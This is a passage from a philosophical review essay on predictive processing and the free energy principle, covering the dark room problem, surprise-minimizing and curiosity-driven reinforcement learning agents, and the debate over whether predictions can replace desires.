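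### Looking like a surprise minimizer and being made to act

Where the argument works, it shows that one can describe a surviving system as if it minimized surprisal. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, a response to Michael Kirchhoff's 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, Friston explains that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence with several possible interpretations. He compares it to treating the moon as a sphere, which involves no approximation if one only wants to describe its movement through space. But even an exact equivalence does not make inference a cause of the system's motion.

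The claim that whatever persists must act to avoid surprise differs from the claim that minimizing prediction error makes a system act, and the two involve different surprisals. A computer that runs a weather model stays dry, powered and at a moderate temperature, so its physical states have low surprisal under their own long-run frequencies, whether its forecasts are excellent or useless. Its forecasting error is the surprisal of tomorrow's weather under the weather model, and training can reduce that error without helping the computer last or giving it any influence over the weather.

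Even when a system can change its surroundings, minimizing free energy doesn't determine whether it adapts to them or reshapes them. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues simulated an agent that learned an efficient route to a set location while its movements gradually changed the environment, as walkers wear a shortcut across a park. The outcome depended on how easily the agent and the environment each changed, which the modellers set. At the extremes, a flexible agent learns in a rigid environment, and a rigid agent reshapes a flexible one.

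In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) tries to derive agency from active inference and to measure it. Kapelko defines an ideal agent by a loss that combines curiosity, measured by prediction error, with empowerment, which is how much information an agent's actions carry about its later sensory states. A third term covers any other goals. To measure a system's agency, one would convert its objective and the ideal agent's into reward functions, standardize them and calculate the distance between them. This distance could help detect unintended goals that a network acquired in training.

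The formula, however, does not match the explanation. The agent is supposed to maximize empowerment, but empowerment is a term in the loss it minimizes, so with positive weights it would give up control over its surroundings. Curiosity has the same problem. Kapelko describes an agent that seeks out situations it predicts badly, but minimizing the curiosity term would make it avoid them. The paper also concludes that agency is likely to emerge spontaneously in large models because the loss is smooth and convex and therefore easy to optimize. It argues for smoothness but does not demonstrate convexity, and it reports no experiments. How easy the loss is to optimize matters only if something in training rewards lowering it. Kapelko admits that the definition has "rather weak formal grounds". Correcting the signs would still not show that minimizing prediction error leads to acting, because the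 drive to control things comes from the empowerment term, which Kapelko adds to prediction error.

In organisms, natural selection closes that gap. Suppose some early animals have bodies that expect a temperature of 20 °C, others 37 °C and others 60 °C, and that all of them act to fulfil these expectations, reducing their prediction error equally well. If only those near 37 °C leave many offspring, after enough generations almost every survivor will expect 37 °C, and a biologist who records their temperatures will find that they avoid improbable ones. Selection on the consequences of each temperature explains this result, whereas prediction error cannot, because it was the same in every group. Selection also explains why the survivors hold that expectation fixed and have sweat glands and shivering muscles to fulfil it.

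## The dark room problem

If an animal acted only to reduce its prediction error, it should apparently look for a dark, silent, empty room and stay there. Nothing happens in such a room, so the animal could predict everything it saw and heard, though it would eventually die of thirst. But animals forage, play and explore, and people find even a few hours in such a room unpleasant. Either something other than prediction error drives behaviour, or the room is a worse place to minimize prediction error than it seems.

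The hallway light was a small example of the same problem. Once its model can learn, a system can reduce prediction error as much by keeping the light off as by keeping it on.

### From Nirvana to the dark room

In 1992, the mathematician David Mumford proposed that higher areas of the cortex send predictions to lower areas, which send back only the features that the predictions missed. In the ideal final state, every prediction would be right and the neurons that report errors would fall silent. Mumford wrote that the cortex is in some sense trying to reach this state, which he compared to Nirvana, a comparison he credited to Tai-Sing Lee. But a brain could also silence these neurons by moving to a place where there is little to predict.

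Chris Thornton, an informatics researcher at the University of Sussex, later commented on Friston's theory. *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (Friston, 2010) quotes his complaint that no principle determines which causes a brain's model can represent. Friston answers that the generative model and its priors (the probabilities it starts with) determine this, and that natural selection can shape the model. His reply doesn't mention dark rooms, but where the model comes from became the main issue in the debate about them.

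Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) wrote *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation in which a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher disagree. Thornton, the information theorist, presents a dilemma. If an agent measures surprise by how often it has received each kind of sensory input, its best plan is to find the least stimulating place it can and stay there. If it measures surprise against a model of the world, and theorists can choose any model, the dark room is no longer a problem, but the theory seems to be true by definition.

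Sun and Firestone reopened the argument in 2020, in a journal exchange that drew several replies. Lundh quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who still raises the objection in his most recent book. Godfrey-Smith argues that perception and action do more than reduce surprise, because a dark room has limited appeal and is a biological dead end. Lundh disagrees because human models include a preference for light, so a person who entered a dark room would switch on the lamp. A person surely would, but critics ask what justifies assuming a preference in a theory built on prediction.

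### Three problems with one name

In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims (2017) distinguishes three problems in the debate and calls them the negative problem, the positive problem and the problem of triviality.

The negative problem, which the story illustrates, is that an animal that always minimizes surprise should avoid all stimulation, because any stimulus changes what it senses and so seems to be at least slightly surprising. To escape this conclusion, a theorist must deny either that every stimulus is surprising or that every action minimizes surprise.

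The positive problem remains even if animals have no reason to seek darkness. An animal that seeks only what it expects should be dull and cautious, and fail to exploit good luck. Sims quotes two examples from the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw. They ask whether a wolf that eats deer only because its ancestors usually did would eat no more than usual when deer suddenly became plentiful. They also ask whether a woman who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be such an improbable state for her.

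A theory that answers the first two problems too easily risks being trivial. If theorists can add an expectation of deer, wealth or light whenever an animal seeks one, the theory is compatible with any behavior and therefore makes no predictions.

Clark (2017), in *A nice surprise?*, also counts three versions of the problem but divides them differently. His "death trap" is the negative problem. In his "boredom trap", the agent stays alive but seeks only the experiences it already expects. In the third version, the agent explores just enough to protect itself against future uncertainty. Clark considers this version potentially the most damaging, because people seem to value novelty for its own sake and have built traditions of art and entertainment around being surprised.

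One solution is to accept that some actions don't minimize surprise. An animal could also learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, without any model of why they do. Sims grants that this would solve all three problems at once, but few defenders want it because it gives up on explaining perception and action with a single principle. Some versions use a predictive model to determine when to rely on reward learning. Sims argues that these are no longer mixed theories, because minimizing surprise again governs everything, so they need another solution to the dark room problem.

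### Surprise relative to a model

The usual answer is that the dark room is surprising to the agent. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) argue in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* that the objection confuses two quantities, H[S] and H[S|m]. H[S] is the entropy of the agent's sensations, which is lowest where nothing changes. H[S|m] is the expected log loss of the agent's model m, although the notation resembles that of a conditional entropy. It equals H[S] plus the divergence between what the agent senses and what the model predicts. A dark room lowers the entropy but can greatly raise the divergence.

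Suppose an agent has a fixed model that gives "fed" a probability of 0.9, "hungry" 0.09 and "dark" 0.01. It can live in a dark room, where it senses only darkness, or in a lit room, where it is fed 90% of the time and hungry the rest. The surprisal is 0.105 nats for "fed", 2.41 for "hungry" and 4.61 for "dark".

| | Entropy of what the agent senses | Average surprisal under its fixed model |
|---|---|---|
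| Dark room | 0 | 4.605 |
| Lit room | 0.325 | 0.336 |

The dark room has lower entropy but far higher surprisal under the model. An agent that minimizes surprisal therefore leaves at once, even though nothing in the room ever changes.

An animal whose model predicts darkness can minimize prediction error by staying in the dark. Friston and colleagues cite animals that evolved to live in caves as real dark-room agents. Friston writes that such agents "can only exist if they can exist". He says the tautology is deliberate and compares it to the idea that fit organisms are the ones that survive.

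This answers the negative problem, provided that the model stays fixed. Suppose instead that the agent learns, and its starting probabilities carry the weight of 100 past observations, 90 of being fed, 9 of being hungry and 1 of darkness. If someone locks it in the dark room for 71 observations, it will give darkness a probability of 0.42, a surprisal of 0.865 nats. Under the same updated model, the lit room would average 0.872 nats. When the door opens, an agent that compares the rooms by its current model will stay in the dark room because the surprisal there is lower.

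So leaving the room, like holding the hallway switch, requires an expectation that stays fixed. Schwartenbeck and colleagues stipulate that the beliefs defining an agent's goals stay fixed in this way. Whether a brain could hold an expectation so firmly is a separate question.

### Predictable hunger

People who first hear of the dark room often reply that anyone inside would get hungry and leave. Sun and Firestone agree in *The Dark Room Problem*, but ask why minimizing prediction error should make her leave. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that someone lying in the dark with her eyes shut can easily predict her hunger: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." Klein made the point in 2018 in *What do predictive coders want?*, where he argues that the proposed solutions based on predictive coding either fit the evidence badly or require too much computation.

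A more detailed version of the reply appeals to the senses that monitor the inside of the body. The brain constantly receives signals about blood sugar, temperature and the state of the gut, and it has to predict these as well as sights and sounds. Clark argues that as the body's condition changes, the brain assigns more or less precision to different errors, so that food matters more to a hungry animal. On this view, the dark room seems predictable only if these bodily signals are ignored.

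But Klein's point applies to signals from the gut as much as to any others. An accurate model of the body might give hunger a probability of 0.95 after a day without food, so hunger would have a surprisal of only 0.05 nats. A model that always gives "fed" a probability of 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for hunger, so its surprisal is at least 2.3 nats. The second model gets the agent out of the room, but it predicts what happens there less accurately. Sensing the body therefore isn't enough, because the agent also needs an expectation of being fed that doesn't depend on where it is.

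Baltieri and Buckley (2019) simulated the dark room problem in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*. They trace the paradox mainly to the long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. If that belief is wrong, an agent can avoid the room by expecting things that are not true of it. This reply is coherent, but it weakens the idea that better prediction leads to action, because training a forecaster to be accurate would tend to remove the false expectations that are supposed to make it act.

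Sims points out that the source of the expectation matters, because if the brain merely represents the body's needs, it's unclear why it wouldn't revise that representation when the body went hungry. He suggests that fixed features of the body, such as metabolism, may serve as the expectation. His example is the daily clock of cyanobacteria, which photosynthesize by day and fix nitrogen at night because the two processes are chemically incompatible. The clock keeps running without light. When the bacterium photosynthesizes at an unexpected hour, phosphate builds up and resets the clock, so one can treat the clock's rhythm as a prior and the phosphate as a prediction error.

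The example shows that an expectation in this broad sense needs no brain. But it is a poor model for leaving the dark room, because the bacterium corrects its clock to match the light, as a learner would, while an animal that leaves to find food has to change its situation to match what it expects.

### Who chooses the model?

Thornton's contribution to the 2012 conversation describes four robots filming a football match. All four minimize surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently. A patch of pink appears in the top right corner of the picture.

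The first robot bases its probabilities on how light falls on solid objects. Pink is a slightly unlikely colour for anything in a stadium, so the robot moves to get a sharper view of the pink patch and crashes into a barrier. The second considers only the statistics of the image, expects blobs, and does nothing. The third expects every patch to have a texture. It wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, and stays there. The fourth understands football and the world in general, recognizes the patch as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

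Thornton concludes that "minimize surprise" doesn't determine what a robot should do until someone has decided how the robot assigns probabilities. In Friston and colleagues' conversation, Clark replies that this choice is more constrained than it looks, because if the robots had to survive and reproduce, selection would remove the ones with useless measures of surprise. Friston goes further, saying that one model will have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a robot designer would select it.

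Clark's reply is right about selection, but Friston's addition is doubtful. The second robot has very low surprise but films nothing useful, so a designer who wanted good pictures of the match would reject it.

The same difficulty affects evolution, because a perfectly adapted animal's average surprisal equals the entropy of its sensations. In the two-room example, an agent perfectly adapted to the lit room would average 0.325 nats and one perfectly adapted to the dark room would average zero. If evolution selected for the lowest average surprisal, it would favor the agent in the dark room. Measuring surprisal relative to a model explains why a forager leaves a dark room, but not why foragers exist.

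Friston limits his claim to a given environment, and he argues that creatures that stay only briefly in a narrow range of states have higher average surprise and lower fitness. An agent that starved in the dark would indeed soon leave its usual states, but it is unfit because it dies. Clark makes a similar point by asking which inhabitant of a wood is optimal, given that many species live there, each adapted in its own way. Friston answers that one could in principle rank them by average surprise. That ranking would favour animals with monotonous lives, and biologists have no reason to think those are the fittest.

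### An explanation for any behaviour

If animals leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger there, one can explain anything they do the same way. By that reasoning, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and they give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone, who give these examples, say that such answers may sound profound in some moods but in others only make one repeat the question.

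Sun and Firestone compare this to an earlier dispute. The psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement, meaning that animals repeat what has brought them rewards. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1959 that people talk to themselves when nobody is around, play music in private and imitate the sound of cars, though nobody rewards them for it. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves, because they find these things rewarding. Chomsky replied that reinforcement then explains nothing. Either talking to oneself is not rewarding in any real sense, or "rewarding" just means that people do it. Sun and Firestone think the same dilemma applies to self-prediction.

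The mathematics largely supports them. Clark himself cites a formal result, published by Lawrence Brown in 1981, that any behaviour is optimal under some set of priors. In the two-room example, swapping the probabilities of "dark" and "fed" turns an agent that leaves the dark room into one that never does. Both agents minimize surprisal, so an observer who doesn't know the probabilities in advance can't use that rule to predict which room an agent will choose.

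Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that the predictions behind action are systematically optimistic. The body keeps expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, and this drives the search for food. Optimism also occurs at higher levels, where it is more flexible. A child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics may find out that she isn't and lower her expectations, which then work less like a goal and more like a belief. Innate needs, habit, success and the influence of others give expectations the precision to resist evidence. A hunger striker's ideals can temporarily have more precision than the signals from her stomach.

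Their best evidence is the placebo effect. People who confidently expect pain relief feel less pain, and the effect reaches the spinal cord and varies when experimenters change how confident people are. This is good evidence that expectations can alter the body, but the people in these experiments already wanted relief, so the experiments don't show that expecting something makes a person want it.

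Van de Cruys and colleagues also argue that the charge of circularity applies to ordinary psychology. Explaining giving to charity by a wish to be charitable is, in their view, no more informative than explaining it by prediction error minimization. They say that prediction error minimization makes highly testable claims, because once researchers have specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else the organism does must follow from reducing long-term prediction error.

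This would be a real test if researchers fixed the expectations before they looked at the behaviour. For example, they might estimate an animal's expected blood sugar from how it feeds in one setting, then use that estimate to predict what risks it would take for food in another. In their reply, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone complain that the defenders never say what evidence should lower anyone's confidence in the theory.

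Sun and Firestone also imagine a better room, with a thermostat, an intravenous drip with the right balance of nutrients, and whatever else the body needs. An agent whose fixed expectations concerned only its bodily condition should be content in this "Homeostatic Room", yet few people would stay. Defenders can add expectations of friends and hikes, but Sun and Firestone think this reintroduces desires under another name, since which expectations count as optimistic depends on what a person wants. An ascetic, for example, might look forward to a day of solitary meditation instead of a feast. Seth and colleagues (2020) reply instead that leaving the room allows better predictions later.

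The charge of triviality is less serious than it first appears, for two reasons. Natural selection also sounds circular when stated as the survival of the fittest, but Sims notes that almost nobody concludes from this that it isn't an empirical theory. He also suggests, much as the reply to Byrnes does, that the free energy principle may be useful for helping researchers build more specific models.

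However, biologists can usually measure which traits help an animal to reproduce without counting its offspring. A theory of action needs a comparable way to find out what an animal expects without reading it off what the animal does. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, adds that describing a phenomenon with great mathematical precision doesn't show that one has found the mechanism behind it. He points out that Chomsky later applied this standard to his own field, where a formal theory of grammar can generate all the right sentences and still be wrong about how people produce them.

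### Agents built to minimize surprise

Machine learning researchers have built agents that minimize surprise and others that seek it. The programmer decides how each agent forms its expectations, so nobody has to guess what it expects.

The best-known surprise minimizer is the agent in *SMiRL* ("surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"; Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019). It has no fixed preferences. It starts each episode with an almost blank model of what it will see, and keeps fitting the model to what it has seen so far. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the new observation, which is surprisal with the sign reversed. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent over many episodes to maximize its total reward.

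The agent also uses the current state of its model to make decisions, so it can learn that an action that is surprising now will make later observations easier to predict. Training favours actions for their effects on later error, so this is a clear case of selection on consequences, in the sense used for the hallway.

One test was a small version of Tetris, with a board 4 squares wide and 10 high and pieces made of 3 squares. The pieces keep coming whatever the player does, and if they pile up to the top, the player loses and the board empties. The model estimated a separate probability of each square being full. If a square has been empty 95% of the time, finding it full has a surprisal of 3 nats and finding it empty only 0.05. The board's surprisal is the sum over its 40 squares. The agent learned to clear rows and keep the pile low without receiving the game's score. In a simple task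 from the shooting game *Doom*, an agent trained the same way learned to dodge fireballs.

These results impressed people because useful skills came from an objective that critics had associated with doing nothing. But Berseth and colleagues chose worlds in which doing nothing leads to disorder. In another of their tests, the agent started among moving enemies and learned to go through a series of doors to a safe room, where little changed. Escaping the enemies was sensible, but seeking a place where little changes is also what the dark room objection predicts. In a world that was quiet from the start, the same reward would give the agent no reason to do anything.

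Even in Tetris, the agent's incentive to survive depended on what happened after a loss. Losing was surprising because the full board suddenly emptied and the pieces began to fall again. If the screen had frozen instead, it would have been perfectly predictable from then on, and the agent could have minimized surprise by losing early.

A year earlier, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) had tested the opposite objective in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agents tried to predict the result of each action, and their reward was the prediction error. In 54 environments, most of them video games, many agents made good progress without any reward from the game. They too learned to avoid dying, but for the opposite reason. Death sent them back to the start, which they had seen so often that they could predict it well and got little reward there.

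Burda and colleagues then put such an agent in a three-dimensional maze with a reward at the goal, and added a television that showed a random picture whenever the agent changed the channel. The agent could never learn to predict the next picture, so changing the channel kept producing error. The television drastically slowed the agents' progress toward the goal, although some learned to reach it reliably after much longer training. This became known as the noisy television problem, and it mirrors the dark room problem. An agent rewarded for high error can stop at a source of random noise, where it has as little to learn as an agent rewarded for low error has in a fully predictable room.

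Later designs combine the two drives. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger et al., 2021) gives a single agent two policies that take turns controlling it. One looks for situations that will surprise the other, which then tries to bring the world back to a predictable state. Because the first policy keeps seeking surprises, the agent doesn't stay in the dark room, and the second policy has to learn to control the new situations it meets.

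*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen et al., 2024) describes an agent that chooses at the start of each episode whether to minimize or maximize surprise. It learns by trial and error to favour the objective that lets it change the entropy of its observations most, compared with an agent that acts at random. It learns to create order in a chaotic world and to cause change in a static one. But its designers had to give it the standard for choosing between the two objectives, which measures how much the agent influences what it observes, not how well it predicts.

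## Whether predictions can replace desires

Suppose a thirsty person predicts that she is drinking while a full glass sits untouched on the table. She can remove the error by drinking, or by predicting that she will stay thirsty for now. Sun and Firestone point out that revising the prediction may well be easier, so a theory on which people only minimize prediction error has to explain why people drink instead.

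Everyday psychology explains why a thirsty person drinks water by citing her desire to quench her thirst and her belief that water will quench it. Philosophers distinguish desires from beliefs by their direction of fit. Beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit because they should change when they don't match the world, whereas desires have a world-to-mind direction of fit because the world should change to match them. Someone who believes the hallway light is on when it is off has made a mistake, but someone who wants it on has made no mistake and has a reason to reach for the switch.

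*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) defines the Humean theory of motivation as the view that explaining action toward a goal requires both beliefs and desires, that desires do not reduce to beliefs, and that only desires have motivating force. "Desire" here covers approval and moral judgement as well as urges like hunger.

Someone can reject the Humean theory and still accept both directions of fit. Anti-Humeans think that some beliefs can move people to change the world. Predictive processing seems to support their view, because its only basic mental state is the prediction, and precision determines whether the system revises a prediction to fit the world or changes the world to fit the prediction.

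### How long an expectation must last

When the agent is locked in the dark room, the precision of its starting expectations strongly affects how long it has a reason to leave. With expectations weighted as 100 observations, it no longer had a reason to leave after 71 dark ones. After 900, it gives darkness a probability of 0.901. The surprisal of "dark" is then only 0.104 nats, while that of "fed" has risen from 0.105 to 2.41, so if someone carried the agent out, it would try to get back in.

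Giving the starting expectations more weight, in the same proportions, slows this down.

| Weight of the starting expectations | Surprisal of "dark" after 900 dark observations | Average surprisal of the lit room by then | Dark observations before the agent prefers to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.64 | 71 |
| 10,000 | 2.39 | 0.42 | about 7,050 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.52 | 0.34 | about 705,000 |

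At one observation a minute, the agent settles in after just over an hour in the first case, five days in the second and sixteen months in the third. So an expectation can keep an agent moving even if it can be revised, as long as it changes more slowly than the body runs out of food and water.

Defenders of predictive processing call such expectations stubborn predictions or optimistic priors. Junker and colleagues note that the agent must be optimistic about its surroundings as well as its body. Because real surroundings are often cold or short of food, the agent has to keep believing something false about them.

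Stubbornness also makes it harder to learn what to avoid. If the food in the lit room went bad and made the agent ill, an agent with a weight of 10,000 would need 10,000 bad meals to halve the probability it gives to being fed. An agent with a weight of 100 would need only 100, but it would settle in the dark room within hours. Each observation counts the same whether it shows darkness or illness, so no single weight makes the agent stubborn about one and quick to learn about the other.

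### Klein's dilemma

Klein turns this conflict into a general objection in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021). He builds on the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that "any values can go with any credences", meaning that what people want doesn't follow from what they think likely.

A prediction such as "I drink water when I'm thirsty" can make someone drink only if she doesn't revise it instead. But people stop drinking water when they learn that it is contaminated, or when they begin a fast or a hunger strike. A prediction that can't be revised would therefore explain why they drink but not why they stop.

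Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't help. As Junker and colleagues explain, going thirsty for a long time without drinking is evidence against the prediction "I drink water when I'm thirsty", even if nothing is wrong with the water. A theorist could add exceptions for unsafe water or fast days. Sun and Firestone ask how the exceptions would get into an unrevisable prediction, since nobody is born knowing about fasts. They add that a long enough list of exceptions would describe what people do without explaining it.

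The table shows that "unrevisable" is too strong, but Klein's argument doesn't depend on it. People stop drinking from a well as soon as they read a warning sign, but they still try to drink after a day without water, even though the day gives them far more observations than the sign does.

Humeans can explain this easily. The person's beliefs follow the evidence, and her desires change separately, so that she now prefers bottled water.

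### Desires as predictions of different kinds

Clark answers the Humean critics in *Beyond desire?* (2019). He argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape a person's predictions, and that some of these predictions cause actions. On his view, one kind of state therefore serves as both belief and desire. What we call desires are predictions of various forms and time-scales, and the precision of each determines how strongly it motivates us.

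According to Junker and colleagues, Clark's predictions are counterfactual in the sense that the person predicts she is already in the state she desires. Such a prediction is false until the person acts, so it produces an error, unlike the counterfactual predictions that Vance criticized.

Another possible answer to Klein is that expectations also differ in time-scale. A slow expectation of staying healthy could persist for years while the faster expectation of drinking from this well is abandoned. But something must then raise the precision of one expectation and lower that of the other at the right moment. Junker and colleagues insist that this adjustment must itself follow from Bayesian inference. If the person can adjust precision as she sees fit, the explanation assumes a second agent inside her, with desires of its own.

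Klein raises a different problem, which he credits to Wolfgang Schwartz. According to most versions of predictive coding, people perceive whatever their best current hypothesis predicts. Klein says that, taken literally, this would mean we act by hallucinating our goal and moving toward it, which he calls absurd.

Many predictions also fail to produce the behaviour they describe. Sun and Firestone imagine someone who predicts that she will drink too much tonight, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions fulfilled themselves, this one would make her drink more, and her friends, who now predict it too, would encourage her. Similarly, people who foresee a stock market crash don't try to cause one.

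Clark could reply that these predictions lack the precision or the links to the body needed to produce action. That may be true, but the predictions that do have them are mostly predictions of things the person wants, so the reply relies on the desires that the theory was supposed to explain.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that a single state can't be both a belief and a desire. Precision is zero-sum, they say, so a prediction strong enough to move the arm can't also track where the arm is. A single estimate can't represent both that a person's hand is by their side and that they would like it to be holding a mug. Like Vance, they object that people correct errors mid-reach. *Active inference and speech motor control* repeats this objection in discussing speech control.

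Yon and colleagues also give two clinical examples. Some people with a drug addiction expect no pleasure from the drug but still feel a strong compulsion to take it. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel driven to perform actions that they believe have no effect. These cases show that the brain has at least two kinds of state, one of which can occur without the other. They are weaker evidence that the compulsion isn't a prediction, since someone who thinks predictions can replace desires could say that the addict predicts both that she will take the drug and that she won't enjoy it.

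Yon and colleagues accept that parts of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, and deny only that the distinction could be missing everywhere.

### Feelings that set precision

Feelings could explain how precision changes without a second agent to change it. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) start from "first priors", predictions that the brain prioritizes over others. They argue that feelings adjust precision to the situation, so that people experience their surroundings through their desires, as offering things to do. For example, a bakery looks inviting to a hungry person.

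*Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) describes first priors as innate expectations of the conditions a body needs, and explains how a feeling could carry the necessary information. On one proposal, people feel good when their prediction error is falling faster and faster, and bad when the fall slows down. The feeling then raises or lowers their confidence in what they are doing, without an inner agent having to decide anything.

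But this kind of signal measures only how quickly error is falling, and error also falls while an agent gets used to the dark. Something must already make hunger count as an error, however long it lasts. In Kiverstein and colleagues' account, the first priors would have to do this, which they can only do if experience doesn't weaken them.

Krupnik argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. At the top of his hierarchy is "raw desire", a conscious expectation of feeling better, and particular desires are ways of fulfilling it. In one of his examples, a hungry person finds the fridge empty. She can't reduce the error by eating until she goes to a shop, so for now she revises her expectation of feeling better and puts up with the hunger.

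This is a sensible account of when revising an expectation is better than acting on it, which most of the debate lacks. But it works because she revises only her short-term expectation. She still expects to feel better eventually, and this lasting expectation has the world-to-mind direction of fit that Humeans attribute to desire. Krupnik also says that a desire for candy is really about feeling better oneself. That is hard to reconcile with parents wanting their children to do well after the parents have died.

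### A separate place for preferences

Junker and colleagues think both sides have overlooked a change in the theory. They distinguish two versions of predictive processing that their opponents and allies have often treated as one.

In the optimistic version, everything is a prediction, and an agent that keeps predicting a favourable outcome, even against the evidence, will act until the prediction comes true. The agents in the reflex arc and mountain car simulations fit this version, as does Clark's account of desire.

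Junker and colleagues trace the preference version to work by Friston and colleagues in 2015. In this version, the agent scores its plans by expected free energy, which depends partly on its preferred outcomes. If the agent's preferences assign a high probability to tasting coffee, a plan that includes pouring a cup scores better.

The usual mathematical form keeps the agent's information in separate tables. *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (2022) gives their standard names:

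- A holds the probability of each observation in each hidden state of the world, for example that the lit room will bring food.
- B holds the probability of moving from one state to another, which in these models depends on what the agent does, for example that going through the door leads to the lit room.
- C holds the agent's preferences among observations.

Junker and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that prefers to see red and dislikes seeing blue. It explores a world in which everything turns out to be blue, and correctly records in A that it will see blue wherever it goes. C doesn't change, so the agent can go on expecting blue and preferring red indefinitely.

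The same separation gets the locked-up agent out of the dark room. If C holds its original expectations, with 0.9 for "fed", 0.09 for "hungry" and 0.01 for "dark", and its 900 dark observations change only A, the agent correctly predicts with almost complete confidence that the room will stay dark. But "dark" still has a surprisal of 4.61 nats under C, so the agent leaves when the door opens. It doesn't need the false belief about its surroundings that Baltieri and Buckley's solution to the dark room required.

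This also resolves the puzzles about the drinker and the investor. The investor can predict a crash from what she knows about markets while giving it a very low probability in C.

Proponents don't agree on what to call the contents of C. *Hierarchical Active Inference* says that the theory needs no separate representation of value, because prior beliefs already encode it. *Active Inference* (2026), which proposes using these models to study agency in AI systems, says that active inference explicitly keeps the distinction between belief and desire and treats preferences as desires. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* calls C's counterpart a "desired distribution" and gives it a different symbol from the model that makes predictions.

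A little arithmetic shows why the word "belief" is misleading here. Suppose a designer gives an ordinary reward-seeking agent 4.5 points for being fed, 2.2 for being hungry and 0 for darkness. Raising e to the power of each number gives about 90, 9 and 1. Dividing by their sum, 100, gives 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, which is exactly the C used above. Any finite list of rewards can become a probability distribution in this way, and nothing in the procedure asks how likely the outcomes are. (This is also part of what makes the charge of triviality hard to shake off.)

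Junker and colleagues make the same point without the arithmetic. In Bayesian modelling, a "belief" is any probability distribution over a set of states, and its direction of fit depends on how the system uses it. The agent compares plans against C and doesn't revise C when the world turns out differently, so C works as a desire.

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reach a similar conclusion, although Ramstead is a prominent defender of the free energy principle. They say active inference models of movement need not include desires but models of decisions do, even if the equations don't use the word. In these decision models, some terms represent what the agent desires and others how strongly. They simulated an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, and argue that the models can distinguish a drive for information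 from a drive for reward more finely than everyday language does.

### Preferences learned from experience

Separating C from A and B solves Klein's problem only if the agent doesn't learn its preferences in the same way as its beliefs. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that learns both in the same way. The agent receives no reward and starts without preferences. It explores until it knows its surroundings, then counts what it observes and comes to prefer what it has observed most often. As its preferences become more certain, it explores less and seeks out what it prefers. In a world that keeps changing, its preferences remain uncertain and it continues to explore.

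Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. At first it orders at random and keeps a tally of what it eats. By chance it has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it begins to favour spaghetti, which increases spaghetti's lead in the tally. Eventually it concludes that it is a creature that enjoys spaghetti, and eats it every night from then on.

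The rule could explain some preferences, since people do grow fond of what they are used to. But Junker and colleagues point out that people can tell whether they like a dish after one bite and nobody has to learn to dislike pain. In some of Sajid and colleagues' simulations, the agent met obstacles more often than its goal and learned to seek out the obstacles.

The rule also brings back the dark room problem. If the agent's preferences, C, start with a weight of 100 and it updates them by counting observations, 900 dark observations raise the preference for "dark" to 0.90, as they did when it had only one set of expectations. Keeping separate tables for predictions and preferences makes no difference if the agent fills both in from the same counts.

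### Parsimony or completeness

Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive processing cannot be parsimonious and also explain all of human action. If it has only predictions and one rule for revising them, it leaves parts of action unexplained. To explain all of action, it needs desires and a separate way of learning them. It then looks much like reinforcement learning or Bayesian decision theory, which have always treated probabilities and values separately.

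Junker and colleagues support the first half with further cases that the optimistic version handles badly. One concerns ties, as in the old story of a donkey halfway between two equal bales of hay. If two predictions are equally precise, what makes the agent pick one? Some philosophers think that breaking a tie requires an intention, a state distinct from both belief and desire. Junker and colleagues deny that random noise could break the tie, because the options would then no longer be equal. This seems mistaken, since someone who tosses a coin to choose between two holidays hasn't made either of them better. A Humean agent with two equal desires also needs a tie-breaker.

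Dieting is a better case. On the optimistic version, a dieter has to keep predicting that she won't eat the cake. On the preference version, she can predict that she would enjoy the cake, as dieters usually do, and still choose the salad because another plan scores better overall.

The claim about learning is less secure, because an agent can change what it seeks without changing C. Suppose C gives "thirst quenched" a probability of 0.9, "thirsty" 0.09 and "ill" 0.01. While the water is clean, drinking leads to an outcome with a surprisal of 0.105 nats under C, compared with 2.41 for going thirsty. Then the agent learns that the water is contaminated and will make it ill 95% of the time. The expected surprisal of drinking rises to 0.95 × 4.61 + 0.05 × 0.105, or about 4.4 nats (leaving out the value of information), so the agent stays thirsty and looks for something else. Ordinary Bayesian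 updating has changed its beliefs about the consequences of drinking but not its preferences.

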